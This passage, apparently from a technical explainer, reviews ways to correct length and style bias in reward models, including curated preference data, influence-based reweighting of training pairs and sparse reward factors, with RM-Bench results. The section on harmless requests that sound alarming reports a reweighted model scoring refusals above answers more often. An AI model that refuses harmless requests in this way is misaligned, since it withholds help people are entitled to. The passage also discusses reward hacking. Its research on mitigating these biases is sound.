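The ties discourage any preference that doesn't depend on the prompt, including preferences for clear writing and correct spelling as well as for length. A network could also satisfy the ties by recognising off-topic responses and giving them all similar scores, while still rewarding length among relevant ones. The researchers tested the method by planting a phrase in preferred responses, but this test cannot show whether the method leaves the right amount of credit for length.

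### Curating data on a large scale

The preference data for the Skywork-Reward-V2 models consists of 26 million pairs that people and language models selected from a pool of 40 million. *Patterning in Practice*, by Wang and colleagues, reproduces the RM-Bench results, in which the version based on Llama-3.1-8B scores 97.0% on Easy, 95.0% on Normal and 86.5% on Hard. A model that judges content this well can make far fewer errors on Hard without losing accuracy on Easy.

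This model appears above as Skywork-Llama-8B. RM-Bench results suggest that it slightly prefers richer style, but in the mathematics test it chose the wrong answer more often when the correct one was wordy. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, which was also trained on curated data, wordiness lowered accuracy by 25 points. Curators who mainly discard pairs won by padded responses may teach a model that wordiness itself is a fault. Testing a curated reward model on correct answers of several lengths would reveal this.

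### Reweighting pairs by their measured influence

In a method called patterning, Wang and colleagues keep the existing pairs and change how much each one counts. They first train an ordinary reward model, then sample many slightly different versions of its weights. Some versions have lower loss on a given training pair, and some have lower loss on RM-Bench's Hard split. If the two losses tend to fall together, giving that pair more weight should improve accuracy on Hard. The measure for pair j and split s is

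χ = −Cov(loss on split s, loss on pair j − average training loss),

with the covariance taken over the sampled versions. A negative value means that increasing the pair's weight should lower the loss on that split.

The researchers then choose target changes in loss for the three splits and solve for the smallest set of weight changes that should produce them. Their main target raises the loss on Easy and lowers it on Normal and Hard. About 5% of the 74,508 pairs receive negative weights, so the researchers swap the labels on those pairs. They then retrain the model on the reweighted data.

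Over five seeds with Gemma 2 9B, RM-Bench accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard and fell by 14.0 on Easy. Overall accuracy changed little, from 66.9% to 66.4%.

A control based on length alone did much worse than patterning. Weights that depended only on the difference in word count raised Hard accuracy from 42.0% to 72.0% but lowered Easy accuracy from 87.6% to 46.3%. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, fell by 9.4 points, compared with 1.5 for patterning in the same run. However, the control corrected for length much more strongly than patterning did, and the researchers did not tune its strength, so the result does not show that patterning is better than a well-tuned length correction.

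Measuring the influence of every pair took about 2,000 hours on current data-centre processors. The weights can be reused within a model family. They raised scores on Hard by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 points for Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B, with a standard error of 1.6.

### Whether a loss on Easy is lost signal

If a remedy removed a fixed bonus for richer style without changing how the model scores content, accuracy on Easy and Hard would move to the Normal level. For the Gemma model, Easy would fall from 87.6% to 70.6%, and Hard would rise from 42.4% to 70.6%.

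A loss of 14.0 points on Easy is therefore within the range that removing the cue would produce, and patterning's target explicitly included it. But full removal would also raise overall accuracy from 66.9% to 70.6%. If overall accuracy only stays level, that suggests the model lost some signal or judges content less reliably when styles differ. The results by subject help show where the loss occurred.

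| Subject | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% → 65.5% | 73.2% → 74.3% | 29.9% → 65.9% |
| Code | 73.0% → 73.2% | 52.2% → 52.9% | 29.1% → 29.4% |
| Mathematics | 88.7% → 77.3% | 60.6% → 58.4% | 21.4% → 35.2% |
| Harmful requests to refuse | 99.1% → 92.8% | 98.6% → 99.4% | 96.9% → 99.8% |
| Harmless requests that sound alarming | 96.3% → 52.2% | 92.2% → 75.4% | 74.9% → 89.1% |

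In chat, Normal rose slightly and Hard rose by 36 points, so Easy seems to have fallen because a cue was removed. Easy and Hard are now equal, but both are more than eight points below Normal. The model may favour rich style on some prompts and plain style on others.

The harmless requests show a real loss of signal. When the request is a question about killing an enemy in a video game, for example, the right response answers it and the wrong one refuses. Refusals are short, so the right response is usually longer even when the styles match. The reweighting penalised length and made the model score refusals above answers more often.

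Wang and colleagues traced much of this loss to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. Patterning had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27 and swapped the labels of 27% of them. Resetting their weights to 1 reduced the loss on Normal for harmless requests from 16.8 points to 4.5, and the gain on Hard across all subjects remained at 14.6 points. Few remedies let researchers check so directly which data caused the damage.

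A more detailed target, with separate goals for each subject, also avoided most of the loss. It raised overall accuracy on RM-Bench by 1.7 points but lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points, while the simpler target lowered it by 1.4. The targets came from RM-Bench, which was also used for testing, so the method may have fitted that benchmark at the expense of others. RewardBench 2 isn't a fully independent check either, because the researchers consulted it when choosing their settings.

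### Sparse reward factors

Some researchers change the model so that it has less room for shortcuts, without naming any of them. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, write the reward as

r(x, y) = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θ_Kφ_K,

where θ_k is how strongly factor k is present in the response and φ_k is how much that factor counts for all responses. Neither can be negative, and training favours values near zero, so a few factors should explain each reward. Both are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers, which lets the model represent uncertainty.

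Duan and colleagues report less reward hacking and better accuracy on unfamiliar data than strong baselines. They argue that sparsity suppresses spurious factors, but it favours factors that explain many labels for a small sparsity penalty, and length is often one of them. The same objection applies to other methods that split the hidden state without specifying the shortcut, such as CausalRM. A sparse model may make a length factor easier to find and remove, but someone still has to decide whether it belongs in the reward.

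### Deciding which remedy to use

Four questions narrow the choice.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can the feature be measured in each response? | Estimate its effect within prompts and subtract part of it | Build contrasting examples for a projection, or change the training data |
| Does its proper effect depend on the question? | Correct each type of prompt separately, or learn a prompt weight as ALBM does | Use one correction for all prompts |
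| Is retraining possible? | Add, curate or reweight pairs | Calibrate or project at several strengths |
| Do labels free of the bias exist? | Use them to set the size of the correction | Compare several sizes under optimisation |

Clean labels matter most, and a small set is enough for a simple correction. The developer takes the finished reward model's score gap Δr and the length gap Δℓ for each pair, and fits

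P(first response is better) = σ(a · Δr + b · Δℓ).

The corrected score is r + (b/a) · ℓ. In the two-feature model, b/a is −0.5 in case A, where the whole length effect is bias, and zero in case B, where all of it is genuine preference. If half of the effect is bias, b/a is −0.25, and full decorrelation would overcorrect. Fitting essays and factual questions separately allows length to count for one and not the other.

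Without clean labels, a weak correction is safer than a complete one. A developer who can't retrain could start with a within-prompt length penalty or a projection at half strength. If retraining is possible, adding pairs in which a short, complete answer beats a padded one trains the model to distinguish completeness from length more directly than any length penalty does. For flattery and other cues that are sometimes useful, the added pairs need to include cases where the cue is useful and cases where it isn't, such as users who are right and users who are wrong.
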